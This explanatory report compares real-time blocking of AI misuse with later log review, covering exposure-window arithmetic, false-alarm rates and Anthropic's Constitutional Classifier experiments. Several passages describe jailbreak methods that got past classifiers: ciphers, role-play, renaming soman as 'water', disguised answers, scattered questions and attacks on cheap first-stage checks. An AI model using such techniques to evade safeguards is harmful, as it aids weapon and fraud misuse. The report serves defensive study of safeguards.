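# Blocking AI misuse in real time versus reviewing usage logs afterwards

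## How inline blocking and log review work

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run large AI models on their own computers and let customers use them over the internet, either in a chat product or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests directly. Their terms forbid uses such as developing weapons, writing malware and running scams. Providers train their models to refuse such requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are wordings and tricks that get around this training. Providers therefore add defenses outside the model.

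Inline blocking means checking a request or an answer while the provider is serving it, and being able to stop it. Log review means using software, human readers or both to examine stored records of use after customers have received their answers. Engineers also call inline blocking synchronous or real-time monitoring, and log review asynchronous or offline monitoring. Large providers generally use both and have to decide how much to rely on each for a given kind of misuse.

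### The path of one request

When a customer asks a chat model for an email that looks like a bank's and tells its reader to confirm a password, the provider can usually tell which account sent the request, when that account opened, how it pays and which network address it uses. The provider can tell much less when the customer uses another company's app built on the API, because every request then comes from the app's developer. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers, recommends attaching a stable code for each end user, so that OpenAI can block one person without blocking the developer's other customers.

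Before the model writes anything, another model, called a classifier, can score how likely the request is to be misuse. If it gives the bank email 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the provider has set the threshold at 0.9, the customer gets a refusal. The check often covers more than the customer's message. For Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, it also covers saved memory, files and web search results, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, so a block can come from text the user never wrote.

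The model then produces its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most products show each token as soon as the model produces it, so an output check has to keep up with the stream. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that estimates after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful, and stops the stream once the estimate passes a threshold.

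Checking the request and the answer separately can still miss harm that shows only when the two are read together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a riddle about capturing "winter's breath". The answer seems whimsical on its own, but read with the clues in the question, it describes how to make hydrochloric acid. The paper's classifier therefore scores the answer together with the question. Inline blocking can normally use only the current exchange (one user message and the model's answer to it) and the earlier part of the same conversation.

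Inline blocking has to act before the output is delivered, because the provider cannot take back the text of the bank email once the customer has it. This matters more for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating software. An agent may send the email itself and collect the passwords. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) notes that nobody can recall data that has already leaked.

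After delivering an answer, the provider stores it and the request for a period that depends on the provider's policy and the customer's contract. Some customers have a zero data retention contract, under which the provider does not store their requests and answers. A hospital that sends patient notes to a model might insist on one. If a hospital employee then asks the model for bank-fraud emails, the provider has no record to examine the following week. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes how the company adds blocking of single requests for such customers, presumably for this reason.

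Log review starts from stored records. Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring* describes one sequence, in which classifiers first label harmful text by category and severity. Other algorithms then look for patterns in a customer's use, such as how often harmful content appears and whether repeated jailbreak attempts suggest intent. A language model may then recheck the flagged material, and an employee may look at cases where the automated result is not confident enough. Reviewers can examine many conversations together and, if the provider allows it, many accounts. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) mentions summarizing single interactions and analyzing the summaries for account-level concerns, comparing sudden spikes of activity with normal use, and matching internal records against outside reports of threats. In the bank example, a reviewer might discover that forty accounts share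 one payment card and all write to bank customers, which no single exchange would reveal.

The next step is account enforcement, in which the provider warns, limits, suspends or bans a user instead of acting on a single request. Closing the account behind the bank emails also stops that user's harmless requests. An inline block refuses only one request, so the user can try another wording a minute later unless someone counts the attempts.

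Each defense also produces information that the other can use. Repeated inline flags can lead to a warning and then to a loss of access. Reviewers who find a new jailbreak in the logs can pass it to the engineers who retrain the classifier. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) lists finding jailbreaks that people actually use as one purpose of offline monitoring.

### Errors and delays

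The miss rate is the share of harmful requests that a defense lets through. If 200 requests for bank-fraud emails arrive and the filter stops 190, its miss rate is 5 percent. A false positive is a legitimate request or user wrongly flagged as misuse, as when a bank's security trainer asks for a sample scam email to show staff and is refused. Lowering the classifier's threshold reduces the miss rate but produces more false positives. Providers accept some false positives on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, for example, describes a safety margin of very likely benign content that the company blocks anyway.

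Because misuse is rare, even a low false positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. If 100 of a million requests are harmful, a classifier that wrongly flags one in a thousand legitimate requests raises about 1,000 false alarms, ten times the number of harmful requests. Pramod and colleagues account for this by limiting the share of benign traffic that a monitor may flag and measuring how much misuse it catches within that limit.

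In log review, detection delay is the time from the first harmful exchange to when the provider notices it, and enforcement delay is the time from noticing misuse to cutting off access or taking other action. Their sum is the exposure window, the time in which misuse can continue. Suppose the customer gets the first bank email at noon on Monday, a reviewer notices at noon on Wednesday, and the provider closes the account at noon on Thursday. The detection delay is two days, the enforcement delay is one day, and the exposure window is three days.

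Inline blocking leaves no exposure window for the requests it stops. If it misses a request, the window stays open until something else closes it, which may never happen in a service with no log review.

Detection delay is sometimes better measured in turns or messages than in hours, since an automated attacker can do in ten minutes what a person does in a week. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, count the attacker's turns before the monitor flags a harmful one. The count is zero if the monitor refuses the first harmful turn, and the full length of the attack if it never catches the campaign. Pramod and colleagues instead define a "harm window" that runs from an agent's first commitment to anything harmful to the execution of the whole goal. In their running example, an agent commits to sending a password-stealing email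 at message 25 and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 1 is early and would interrupt work that is still harmless, while a flag at message 71 is late because the data has already been sent.

### Timing and context are separate choices

Descriptions of the two defenses tend to run together when a check happens and how much material it covers. Pramod and colleagues keep these apart in their formal definition of a monitor. They write the record of an interaction as a trace τ, a list of messages each with a sender, a receiver and some content. A monitor then has three components:

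- a view, V(τ), which fixes the part of the trace it receives;
- a cadence, C(τ), which fixes the messages at which it makes an assessment;
- a scoring function, f, which returns a suspicion score σ at each of those points.

The monitor first flags a conversation at the earliest message t in its cadence where σ is at least the threshold θ. How much of the conversation a monitor sees doesn't depend on when it runs. In a conversation of forty messages, one monitor could run after every message and receive only the newest, another could run after every message and receive everything so far, and a third could run once at the end. Only the third would run too late to stop the conversation.

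Reviewing many requests together helps catch decomposition attacks, which split a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. Someone planning a phishing campaign might ask separately for a polite notice about a locked account, a web form with two fields, and a script that mails a list of addresses. A small business might want any of these. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that gets a model past its safeguards for most questions in a forbidden area, such as a fixed opening text that a user pastes above any question about chemical weapons. Reviewing more exchanges may do little against it, because the harmful request can appear in full in one exchange and the weakness is in the scoring.

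Inline checks can use information from outside the current conversation. Some OpenAI users have received notices that their conversations carry multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk, which suggests that a check counts earlier flags when it handles a new request. Brown and colleagues' system also draws on other people's accounts. It scores each new request and converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. It then compares the embedding with the centers of existing clusters of traffic, which is far quicker than comparing it with every past conversation. If the request scores high, or if its cluster has gathered enough moderately suspicious material from different sessions, a language model examines the request alongside the most relevant earlier ones and allows or refuses it. This requires storing other users' recent suspicious traffic,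 so a provider that uses this kind of inline defense still faces questions about data retention.

Log review can also rely on little context. An employee may open only one flagged prompt, or a nightly program may search stored messages one at a time for a known jailbreak phrase. Both use less context than a classifier that scores whole exchanges as they happen.

Later checks still tend to consider more information, mainly because adding text to an inline check can cause delays and require more computation on live traffic. According to Anthropic's safeguards report, monitoring classifiers can outperform real-time ones because they avoid these limits. Inline checks also cannot use information that does not exist when the request arrives, such as a victim's complaint, a bank's report of a stolen card, or a security company's description of a new criminal group.

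If a test gives a log reviewer a month of conversations but gives an inline classifier only a single message, the two differ in both timing and context. A better result for the reviewer could come from either difference.

### Responses between allowing and refusing

When a system flags misuse, it can stop an answer midway instead of refusing outright. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, part of the manual for Amazon's model-hosting service, describes two ways to do this. In synchronous mode, the system holds back each chunk of the answer until a scan finishes. In asynchronous mode, it sends chunks immediately, scans them in the background, and blocks the rest of the answer if it finds a harmful one. Despite its name, asynchronous mode is also inline blocking, because it too can stop an answer in progress. The modes differ in how much harmful text may get out first.

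A provider can also steer the model's answer. When a classifier detects a likely request for spam or malware, Anthropic can add to the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the conversation.

Another option is to hand the request to a weaker model, because its answer is less dangerous and a legitimate user still gets some help. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains how developers can set this up, and how later turns of the same conversation can go straight to the substitute model for about an hour. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes sending high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, to a model less capable at cyber tasks.

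Finally, the provider can hold a suspicious request for a slower check. OpenAI may delay the answer while it runs further checks, and the text begins to appear only if they pass. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* states that a notice about such a check does not by itself mean the company has found a violation. Cunningham and colleagues similarly use one classifier to screen all traffic and send suspicious exchanges to a second, which needs more compute. Because a flag from the first classifier does not block the request, that classifier can be set to flag liberally.

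The harm from a false positive depends on which of these responses the provider uses. The bank's security trainer waits a few seconds if the provider holds the request, gets a somewhat worse answer if a weaker model responds, and may lose a working day if the provider suspends the account. Two defenses with the same false positive rate can therefore affect legitimate users very differently.

### Five measures for a comparison

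Delay is the extra time a customer waits because of the defense. For streamed answers, it consists of the added wait before the first word and any added pauses afterwards. Log review doesn't delay the answer, but it has a separate detection delay, which is the time between misuse and its discovery.

Computing overhead is the extra computation a defense requires, usually expressed as a share of the computation needed to run the model. An inline defense normally has to screen all the traffic it protects, while log review can use a sample. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) notes that monitors working on text can add significant delay and computing overhead. It recommends probes, small classifiers that need less computation because they reuse the model's internal calculations.

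The burden on legitimate users includes wrongful refusals, delays, weaker answers, mistaken bans and the loss of privacy when a stranger reads their conversations. A low rate of wrongful refusals per request can still be a high rate per person. If a service wrongly refuses one request in a thousand, a researcher who sends 500 requests a day will be wrongly refused about every other day.

Coverage of misuse spread over multiple messages is the share of such campaigns that a defense finds. Brown and colleagues count a campaign as caught when the monitor denies any one of its harmful requests. A campaign therefore counts as caught even if the attacker gets answers to 49 of 50 harmful requests, so coverage needs to be read together with the last measure.

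The harm possible before anyone acts depends on the exposure window and on how much an attacker can do within it, which varies with the kind of misuse. Anthropic's safeguards report assumes that a person without expertise who wanted to build a biological or chemical weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. A provider that notices such a person after two days may still prevent most of the harm. But if an attacker needs only a single answer, only an inline check can stop the first use, because log review happens afterwards.

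## Calculating the harm done before a defense acts

A small model is enough to compare a leaky inline check with a slow log review. Suppose a user sends L harmful requests a day and would keep going for T days. Inline blocking misses a share m of the requests and stops the rest. Log review stops no single request, but it ends the user's access after an exposure window of W days. The user may then carry on from a new account, working through k accounts in turn. The number of harmful answers the user obtains is

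- m·L·T with inline blocking only,
- L·min(T, kW) with log review only,
- m·L·min(T, kW) with both.

The formula uses min(T, kW), the smaller of the two numbers, because the campaign ends when the user finishes or when the provider closes the last account, whichever comes first.

Suppose L is 40 requests a day, T is 60 days, m is 5 percent, W is 10 days and k is 1 account. These values are illustrative and don't describe a real provider. Without any defense, the user would collect 2,400 answers. The table shows the totals with a defense in place, along with variants for three accounts (k = 3) and for a universal jailbreak (m = 1).

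| Case | Inline blocking only | Log review only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account, m = 0.05 | 120 | 400 | 20 |
| Three accounts, m = 0.05 | 120 | 1,200 | 60 |
| One account, universal jailbreak | 2,400 | 400 | 400 |
| Three accounts, universal jailbreak | 2,400 | 1,200 | 1,200 |

Extra accounts triple the total harm under log review but do not change it under inline blocking, because the classifier in this model scores each request regardless of who sent it. If an attacker has a universal jailbreak, inline blocking is useless and only log review limits the damage.

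Inline blocking alone allows fewer harmful answers than log review alone when m·T is less than min(T, kW). The request rate L cancels out. If the accounts outlast the campaign (kW is at least T), log review stops nothing, and any inline check with a miss rate below 1 does better. Otherwise the condition becomes m < kW/T, which means a miss rate below about 17 percent with one account and below 50 percent with three. Log review matches a 5 percent miss rate over 60 days only if it closes a lone account within three days, or each of three accounts within one day. Under inline blocking, the total keeps growing with T, while log review caps it at 400 for a user with one account. At that miss rate, such a user would get more harmful answers from a service that only blocks if the campaign lasted more than 200 days.

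The miss rate also depends on the attacker's method. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, attacked a small open model behind several safeguards. One attack was a genetic search, which recombines and mutates prompts and keeps the most successful. A guard classifier cut its success rate from 74 percent to 3 percent. Another attack, in which a second model rewrites its own prompts, got past the same classifier 19 percent of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget. Used as values of m, the 3 and 19 percent rates would give 72 and 456 answers, compared with 400 for log review, so which defense allows fewer answers can depend on the attack. These estimates are rough, because the rates count harmful goals for which a deliberate search found a working prompt, and ordinary requests would get through less often.

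The availability of universal jailbreaks also changes as new ones appear and providers fix them. In 2025 Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known ones to be available against its protected models on at most 10% to 20% of days. If m is 1 on that share of days and 0.05 on the rest, the inline total rises from 120 to between 348 and 576, a range that includes the log-review figure. The estimate now looks cautious for public jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states that Anthropic knew of none in more than six months, but that jailbreaks found privately by paid testers and outside experts took longer to fix than the company had hoped.

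### When a few answers are enough

Adding up answers makes sense if each one does roughly the same amount of harm, but sometimes a single answer does all of it. A stalker, for example, needs only one successful answer to find the home address of someone who uses a pseudonym. Log review cannot prevent that harm, however soon it happens, and can only keep the same user from doing it again.

Inline blocking can prevent this kind of harm, but the user may try repeatedly. If each attempt gets through with probability m, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is 1−(1−m)^n. When m is 5 percent, that chance is 64 percent over 20 attempts, and the user needs only 14 attempts for better than even odds. When m is 0.1 percent, the chance over 20 attempts is about 2 percent, and the user needs almost 700 attempts for even odds.

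A limit on attempts can therefore matter as much as a better classifier. If the provider automatically closes an account after five refusals in a row, a user with one account has a 23 percent chance of a leak, and a user with three accounts, who gets 15 attempts, has a 54 percent chance. This rule is a form of account enforcement, but it uses inline flags and acts within seconds, without the delay of ordinary log review.

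Many harms require more than one answer but fewer than thousands. Suppose a project needs 30 answers, and the user repeats each question until it gets through. With log review alone, the user gets all 30 on the first day, nine days before the account closes. With inline blocking alone, each answer takes 20 attempts on average, so the user needs 600 requests, which takes 15 days at 40 a day. With both defenses, the account closes on day ten, when the user has about 20 of the 30 answers. Only the combination stops the project in this example, and the user could still finish it with a second account.

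The result therefore depends heavily on how many answers a real project needs, which is often disputed. Anthropic assumes dozens for a biological weapon, but concedes in its 2026 report that a novice might get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out with no further help. If so, a ten-day window protects far less than the totals in the table suggest.

### Misses that cluster

An average miss rate of 5 percent can mean that every attacker gets an answer on one attempt in 20, or that one attacker in 20 has a method that always works and the other 19 get nothing. In both cases, inline blocking alone lets through an average of 120 answers per attacker. For a harm that needs a single answer, the provider is better off when misses are clustered among a few attackers, because the chance that a given attacker succeeds within 20 attempts drops from 64 percent to 5 percent. For the 30-answer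 project with both defenses in place, clustering makes the outcome worse, because one attacker in 20 gets 400 answers, whereas evenly spread misses give each attacker only about 20.

Real attackers seem to fall somewhere in between. In a public challenge that Anthropic ran on an early version of its classifiers, 339 people got past the defense on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four of them got past it on all eight, so a single value of m describes neither those four nor the rest.

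Misses can also coincide across the two defenses. The table assumes that log review always finds the user in the end. Suppose instead that the review software misses 10 percent of harmful exchanges in a general test, while the inline classifier misses 5 percent. If the errors were independent, both would miss 0.5 percent. For two checks that judge the same input, Alotaibi and Ahmed give the exact joint rate as

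p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1−p₁)·p₂(1−p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. With ρ at 0.43 the joint rate is 3.3 percent, more than six times the independent figure. The review software would then overlook two thirds of the exchanges that had slipped past the inline classifier, although it misses only a tenth of harmful exchanges overall.

The value 0.43 comes from Yang (2026), *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, which tested a set of pattern-matching rules and four language-model judges on 1,119 actions proposed by software agents, 560 of which should have been blocked. Two of the judges each missed 10.5 percent of those 560. Together they missed 5.2 percent, whereas independent errors would have given 1.1 percent. The rules missed 13.4 percent alone but only 1.3 percent when combined with one of those judges, about as expected if their errors were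 independent. The median correlation between two judges' errors was 0.43 when Yang counted an escalation to a human as a miss, and the median between the rules and a judge was close to zero. Yang attributes 32 to 62 percent of the overlap between judges to actions that are hard for any of them to assess. The estimate depends on how one measures difficulty and counts misses.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated between models that are individually more accurate, and between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. A provider that uses one family of its own models for both inline blocking and log review should therefore expect the two to miss some of the same misuse. Mixing methods seems to help. Cunningham and colleagues found that pairing a separate classifier with a probe of the protected model's internals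 gives more independent errors than pairing two separate classifiers. Log review can add further independence by using payment records and victims' complaints, which do not depend on how a request is worded. But if reviewers open only conversations that the inline classifier has flagged, they will miss everything it missed.

A second check's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to how much it will add. When Yang gave the rule layer an extra set of rules for cloud services, the layer's miss rate fell by a fifth, but it caught nothing new among the actions that any three of the judges had all let through. Log review is best judged by how much it finds among the exchanges that inline blocking missed.

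Yang's near-independent result for rules may not hold against attackers, because nobody in that experiment was trying to get past the checks. The rules missed 53 percent of a set of actions they had not been written for, and an attacker who knows the rules can word an action so that none applies. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested attackers that adapt. Their estimates based on testing each safeguard separately were lower than the attack success they measured against all the safeguards together, wherever the data could distinguish the two. The same method estimated wrongful refusals at 60 percent, but the measured rate was 83 percent.

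### What blocked attempts reveal

The formula for the two defenses together keeps W, the time until the account is closed, at ten days regardless of the inline classifier's refusals. In practice, a refusal is also evidence of possible misuse. In the example, the classifier refuses about 38 requests on the first day. If those refusals lead a reviewer to close the account after two days instead of ten, the user gets 4 answers instead of 20.

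A universal jailbreak has the opposite effect because it triggers no refusals, which are the easiest lead for reviewers to follow. If the exposure window grows to 30 days as a result, the user gets 1,200 answers instead of 400. The simple model therefore overestimates the harm from clumsy attackers and underestimates the harm from those with a working universal jailbreak.

An attacker whose request is refused also learns within seconds that the wording failed and can change it, whereas an attacker under log review gets no feedback until the provider closes the account. This is one reason to expect m to rise over a long campaign, unless the provider closes accounts or retrains the classifier as the attempts come in.

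Finally, a single value of W hides the campaigns that nobody finds. If log review catches nine out of ten users after ten days and never catches the tenth, the average total is 600 answers per user, and the uncaught user accounts for 40 percent of all the answers. Exposure windows in published case reports don't cover this group, since every reported case was found.

### False alarms when misuse is rare

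A service with 10 million exchanges a day, 10 of them harmful, might use a classifier that catches 95 percent of misuse and wrongly flags 0.05 percent of legitimate exchanges. The classifier would raise about 5,000 false alarms a day and nine or ten true ones, so roughly one flag in 500 would be correct. The traffic figures are illustrative, but the false-positive rate is realistic, since Cunningham and colleagues' system flagged 0.05 percent of real production queries.

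If the provider automatically blocks every flagged exchange, no human review is needed, but one legitimate exchange in 2,000 ends in a refusal. Users who are wrongly refused can rephrase or go elsewhere. The system makes more than 500 wrongful refusals for each harmful request it stops. Providers may accept this many errors to keep people away from biological weapons, but not to catch spam. Banning an account on a single flag would be far worse, since it would cut off thousands of innocent users every day.

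Human review is impractical at this volume. If each flag takes five minutes to review, 5,000 flags take about 417 hours, which is a full working day for 52 people. The reviewers would spend nearly all of that time reading the private conversations of users who had done nothing wrong.

A second automated check can reduce the number of alarms people must review. If it clears 99 percent of the false alarms and keeps 95 percent of the true ones, about 50 false and nine true alarms remain, which one person can read in around five hours. That calculation again treats errors as independent, but the first classifier's false alarms are likely to be hard cases, such as a virologist's routine questions, so the second check may clear fewer of them. Software can also check far more exchanges than staff could read. The first stage of Cunningham and colleagues' system passed 5.5 percent of traffic to a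 second classifier, which here would mean 550,000 exchanges a day. Human review becomes practical once software has left few enough exchanges to read. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a search of 133 million exchanges that left staff with 62 conversations to read after they had set aside internal and test traffic.

Counting flags by account can help when one account sends many harmful exchanges. Suppose 100,000 users send 100 exchanges each and false flags fall at random. Only about two innocent users a day would then collect three or more flags. If all ten harmful exchanges come from one account, it collects nine or ten flags and stands out. If they come from ten accounts, each shows a single flag and looks like thousands of innocent accounts with one false flag. False flags are not random, however. The virologist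 may collect several every morning, so a rule based on counting flags would pick out users like that too.

Sampling saves computation but also delays detection. A random 1 percent sample of traffic contains one of the ten daily harmful exchanges only about once every ten days. It would take two or three days on average to pick up a user who sends 40 harmful requests a day, so sampling suits long campaigns but is nearly useless against isolated requests.

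Benchmark results can hide how many false alarms a monitor would raise in use, because test sets contain far more misuse than real traffic does. In their comparison, Pramod and colleagues allow a monitor to flag up to 10 percent of benign conversations. On a service with a million benign conversations a day, that would allow up to 100,000 false alarms daily, so a good test score does not show that a company could afford to run the monitor at that setting.

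### From an attacker's time to a risk estimate

The formulas so far treat a refused request as lost, or as one in a series of random retries. But a determined person spends time looking for a wording that works, and *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) builds its estimate around that time. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, wrote the paper with colleagues from Redwood Research, the MATS research program and MIT. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. According to AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, it is meant to connect test results to decisions about whether and how to release a model.

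In the paper, a hypothetical developer's experts first write a set of harmful requests that represent one path to large-scale harm. A red team, people the developer pays to break its defenses, then tries to get useful answers to these requests. For each red team member, the developer plots requests fulfilled against hours spent evading the safeguards, then combines the curves into one estimate.

Banning testers would interrupt the exercise, so the developer leaves their accounts open and tells them when a ban would have come. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the company's identity checks, and the developer adds that time to the project for every ban. If a replacement takes three days and a project would run into ten bans, the safeguards add 30 days to the attacker's project. The simple model leaves out this delay, so a larger k just gives the user more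 answers.

The developer then estimates the yearly damage as

R = a·D·∫ p(t)·f(t) dt.

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D the expected damage from a successful one, p(t) the chance of success after t days of work, and f(t) the distribution of how long people are willing to work. Safeguards change p(t). If an attacker with an unprotected model makes Q useful requests a day, r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards, the attacker also spends E(r) days evading them, so reaching the same chance of success takes r/Q + E(r) days. The risk the assistant adds is R with the safeguarded assistant minus R without the assistant.

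Safeguards can lower risk even if every answer can still be obtained, because delay makes more people give up. Suppose ten people a year attempt a project that needs 60 answers, at two a day, and anyone who finishes has a 10 percent chance of success. If four in ten would keep going for the necessary 30 days, the expected number of successes is 0.4 a year. If safeguards and bans add 90 days, and only one person in 20 would keep going for all 120, the expected number falls to 0.05 a year.

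The harm done before a defense acts depends heavily on timing. Clymer and colleagues count only efforts in which a novice spends more than two weeks as attempts, and they assume that nobody succeeds faster. Their developer retrains its models every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. The experts in the example also judge that a novice gains nothing from answers beyond the first three each day, so someone with a new universal jailbreak would get about three useful answers before the fix. Retraining blocks a jailbreak for every account at once, which makes k irrelevant, but it works only on jailbreaks that somebody has noticed. In 2025, Anthropic estimated that real fixes would take longer, with one to ten days for adjustments to a classifier and weeks to months for deeper flaws. At 40 requests a day, ten days would mean 400 answers.

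If the estimated risk is heading above the limit, the developer gives itself one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. To check whether a month is short enough, the paper simulates many attempts that start at different times, followed by a universal jailbreak that completely defeats the safeguards. People already partway through a project speed up from the point they have reached, but they still need time to finish. With the example's settings, risk passes the limit three months after the jailbreak appears, which leaves time for a one-month response.

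That margin depends on debatable inputs. The simulation assumes that a new jailbreak does not change how many people make an attempt, though a public jailbreak might well lead more people to try. The uplift model assumes that the assistant affects risk only through time, so it leaves out factors such as fear of arrest. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, say that some of its assumptions are false, and describe the one-month period as arbitrary. They argue that a developer can compensate by choosing pessimistic values, at the risk of false alarms.

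They also accept that the argument is hard to make where a few requests can do serious harm. They write that a one-month response would be too slow if a universal jailbreak let someone cause large-scale damage within a few days, and they leave such fast threats as an open question.

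## Experiments on inline classifiers: protection, delay, cost and wrongful refusals

The miss rates and false positive rates in the calculations so far were mostly assumptions. The most complete published measurements come from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a design for blocking weapons-related misuse that the company first described in January 2025 and rebuilt over the following year.

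### The 2025 design

Sharma and colleagues began with a constitution, a written list of content that the classifiers should permit or block. For chemical weapons, for example, they should permit explaining high-school chemistry and naming common medications, but block help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training then wrote requests and answers for every category. The researchers translated and paraphrased this material, rewrote it in the style of known jailbreaks and added attacks from another model. When a new threat appears, engineers can edit the list and generate new examples instead of collecting real ones by hand.

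The researchers used these examples to train two language models, one to score the request and one to score the answer. After each token, the answer classifier produces a raw score z, which a function σ converts into a probability that the complete answer will be harmful. By the end of training, the prediction after token t is

max σ(z_s) over all tokens s ≤ t,

which is the highest probability reached so far. This matches how the check works in use, because a single score above the threshold ends the answer and a lower score later cannot restart it.

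The paper tests two very different systems, whose results are easily confused. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack one of them, a prototype, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The 183 active participants spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They submitted 113 reports. None contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives, although nine reached that level on more than six questions. But the prototype also refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for any company to sell it.

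For the second system, the researchers used smaller classifiers, lengthened the list of permitted content and reset the thresholds. They tested it on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 86 percent of the prompts without the classifiers and 4.4 percent with them. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic said in its announcement that this increase was not statistically significant. The system refused chemistry questions more often than average.

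Unlike in that test, participants in the public challenge of February 2025 adapted their attacks to the classifiers. The classifiers held for five days, but on the sixth and seventh, four participants got through all eight questions, one of them with a jailbreak that Anthropic judged to be universal. Methods that worked included ciphers, role-play and replacing the name of the nerve agent soman with "water". In some ways the challenge was easier than a real attack would be, because an automated grader told participants whether an answer counted and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

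The 4.4 percent figure also comes from scoring complete answers. In live use, the classifier stops an answer partway, and the user keeps whatever has already appeared. When the researchers cut each blocked answer where the classifier would have stopped it, 117 of the 10,000 attempts had already produced harmful information. The classifier therefore usually stops answers in time, but late stops add about one percentage point to the miss rate.

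The classifiers increased the cost of running the model by an estimated 23.7 percent. The researchers calculated this from Anthropic's prices and the average length of real exchanges, about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output. Input made up 97 percent of the text the classifiers processed, so nearly all the added cost came from checking what users sent.

### Scoring the question and answer together

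The "water" trick works against a classifier that receives only the answer, because the answer doesn't show what "water" stands for. Cunningham and colleagues found two groups of attacks that exploit this separation of question and answer. In reconstruction attacks, the user scatters a harmful question across harmless material, such as the functions in a piece of code, and tells the model to assemble and answer it. In obfuscation attacks, the model disguises its answer, for instance by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings". The riddle about "winter's breath" is another example.

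Disguises of this kind also make the model less competent. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, but only 32.3 percent under one such attack and 49 percent under another. The researchers found this only partly reassuring, because the gap between the two attacks suggested that someone could find a disguise that weakens the model even less.

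The exchange classifier replaces the separate input and output classifiers. It first scores the request alone, then scores each new batch of tokens together with the request as the model writes. This helps even when the request looks innocent, because the scattered pieces of a harmful request usually come together once the model starts to answer.

The team then paid outside testers to attack both designs, using eight target questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 such attacks on the older design in 695,000 queries and two on the exchange classifier in 226,000, a little under half the rate. However, the exchange classifier needed 50 percent more computation than the pair it replaced, because a larger model had to process every answer.

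### The average cost of a cascade

A cascade saves computation by running a cheap classifier on everything and a costlier one only on what the cheap one flags. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), give the average cost per exchange as

C = c₁ + f·c₂,

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the cheap and the costly classifier and f is the share of harmless exchanges that go on to the costly one. Harmful exchanges are too rare to affect the average.

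In the first cascade that Anthropic tested, the cheap classifier cost about a third as much as the costly one and escalated about 10 percent of traffic. If running the costly classifier costs 1 (c₂ = 1), the average cost is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, less than half the cost of running it on everything. The cheap classifier accounts for 77 percent of that average. Halving its cost would reduce the average to 0.27, while doubling the escalation rate would raise it only to 0.53. The obvious next step was therefore to make the first check nearly free. With c₁ close to zero and 5.5 percent of traffic escalated, the average falls to about 0.055, about an eighth of the first cascade's.

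A cascade also gives attackers a new target. If they can make the first classifier, which uses less compute, confident that a request is harmless, the stronger classifier never checks it. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that a first stage that performs slightly worse on ordinary test data could perform much worse against someone looking for inputs it misclassifies.

### Reusing the model's own computation

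A linear probe can serve as the first stage because it adds very little computation. While the protected model processes text, it computes a list of numbers called activations for each token. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, a probe on every layer would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

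Training a probe is harder than running it. The labels in the training data cover whole exchanges, but the probe has to give a score at every token. Suppose two answers open with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to describe a weapon. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50 percent throughout the shared paragraph, which is wrong for both. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the error at token t in proportion to

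exp(z̄_t/τ),

where z̄_t is the raw score averaged over the last 16 tokens and τ controls how sharply the weights differ. Tokens that the probe already scores as harmless hardly count, so it can leave the shared paragraph alone. A confident alarm in a harmless answer gets a heavy penalty. The averaging keeps one odd token from stopping an answer.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the attack success rate against the best probe was roughly 1.4 percent. The probe did better than the low-compute classifier from the first cascade and almost as well as the high-compute one, but it flagged more legitimate scientific requests. Averaging the scores of the probe and the high-compute classifier worked better than using either alone. The researchers chose the weights on the same data used to report the result, which somewhat overstates the average's performance, but equal weights did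 nearly as well.

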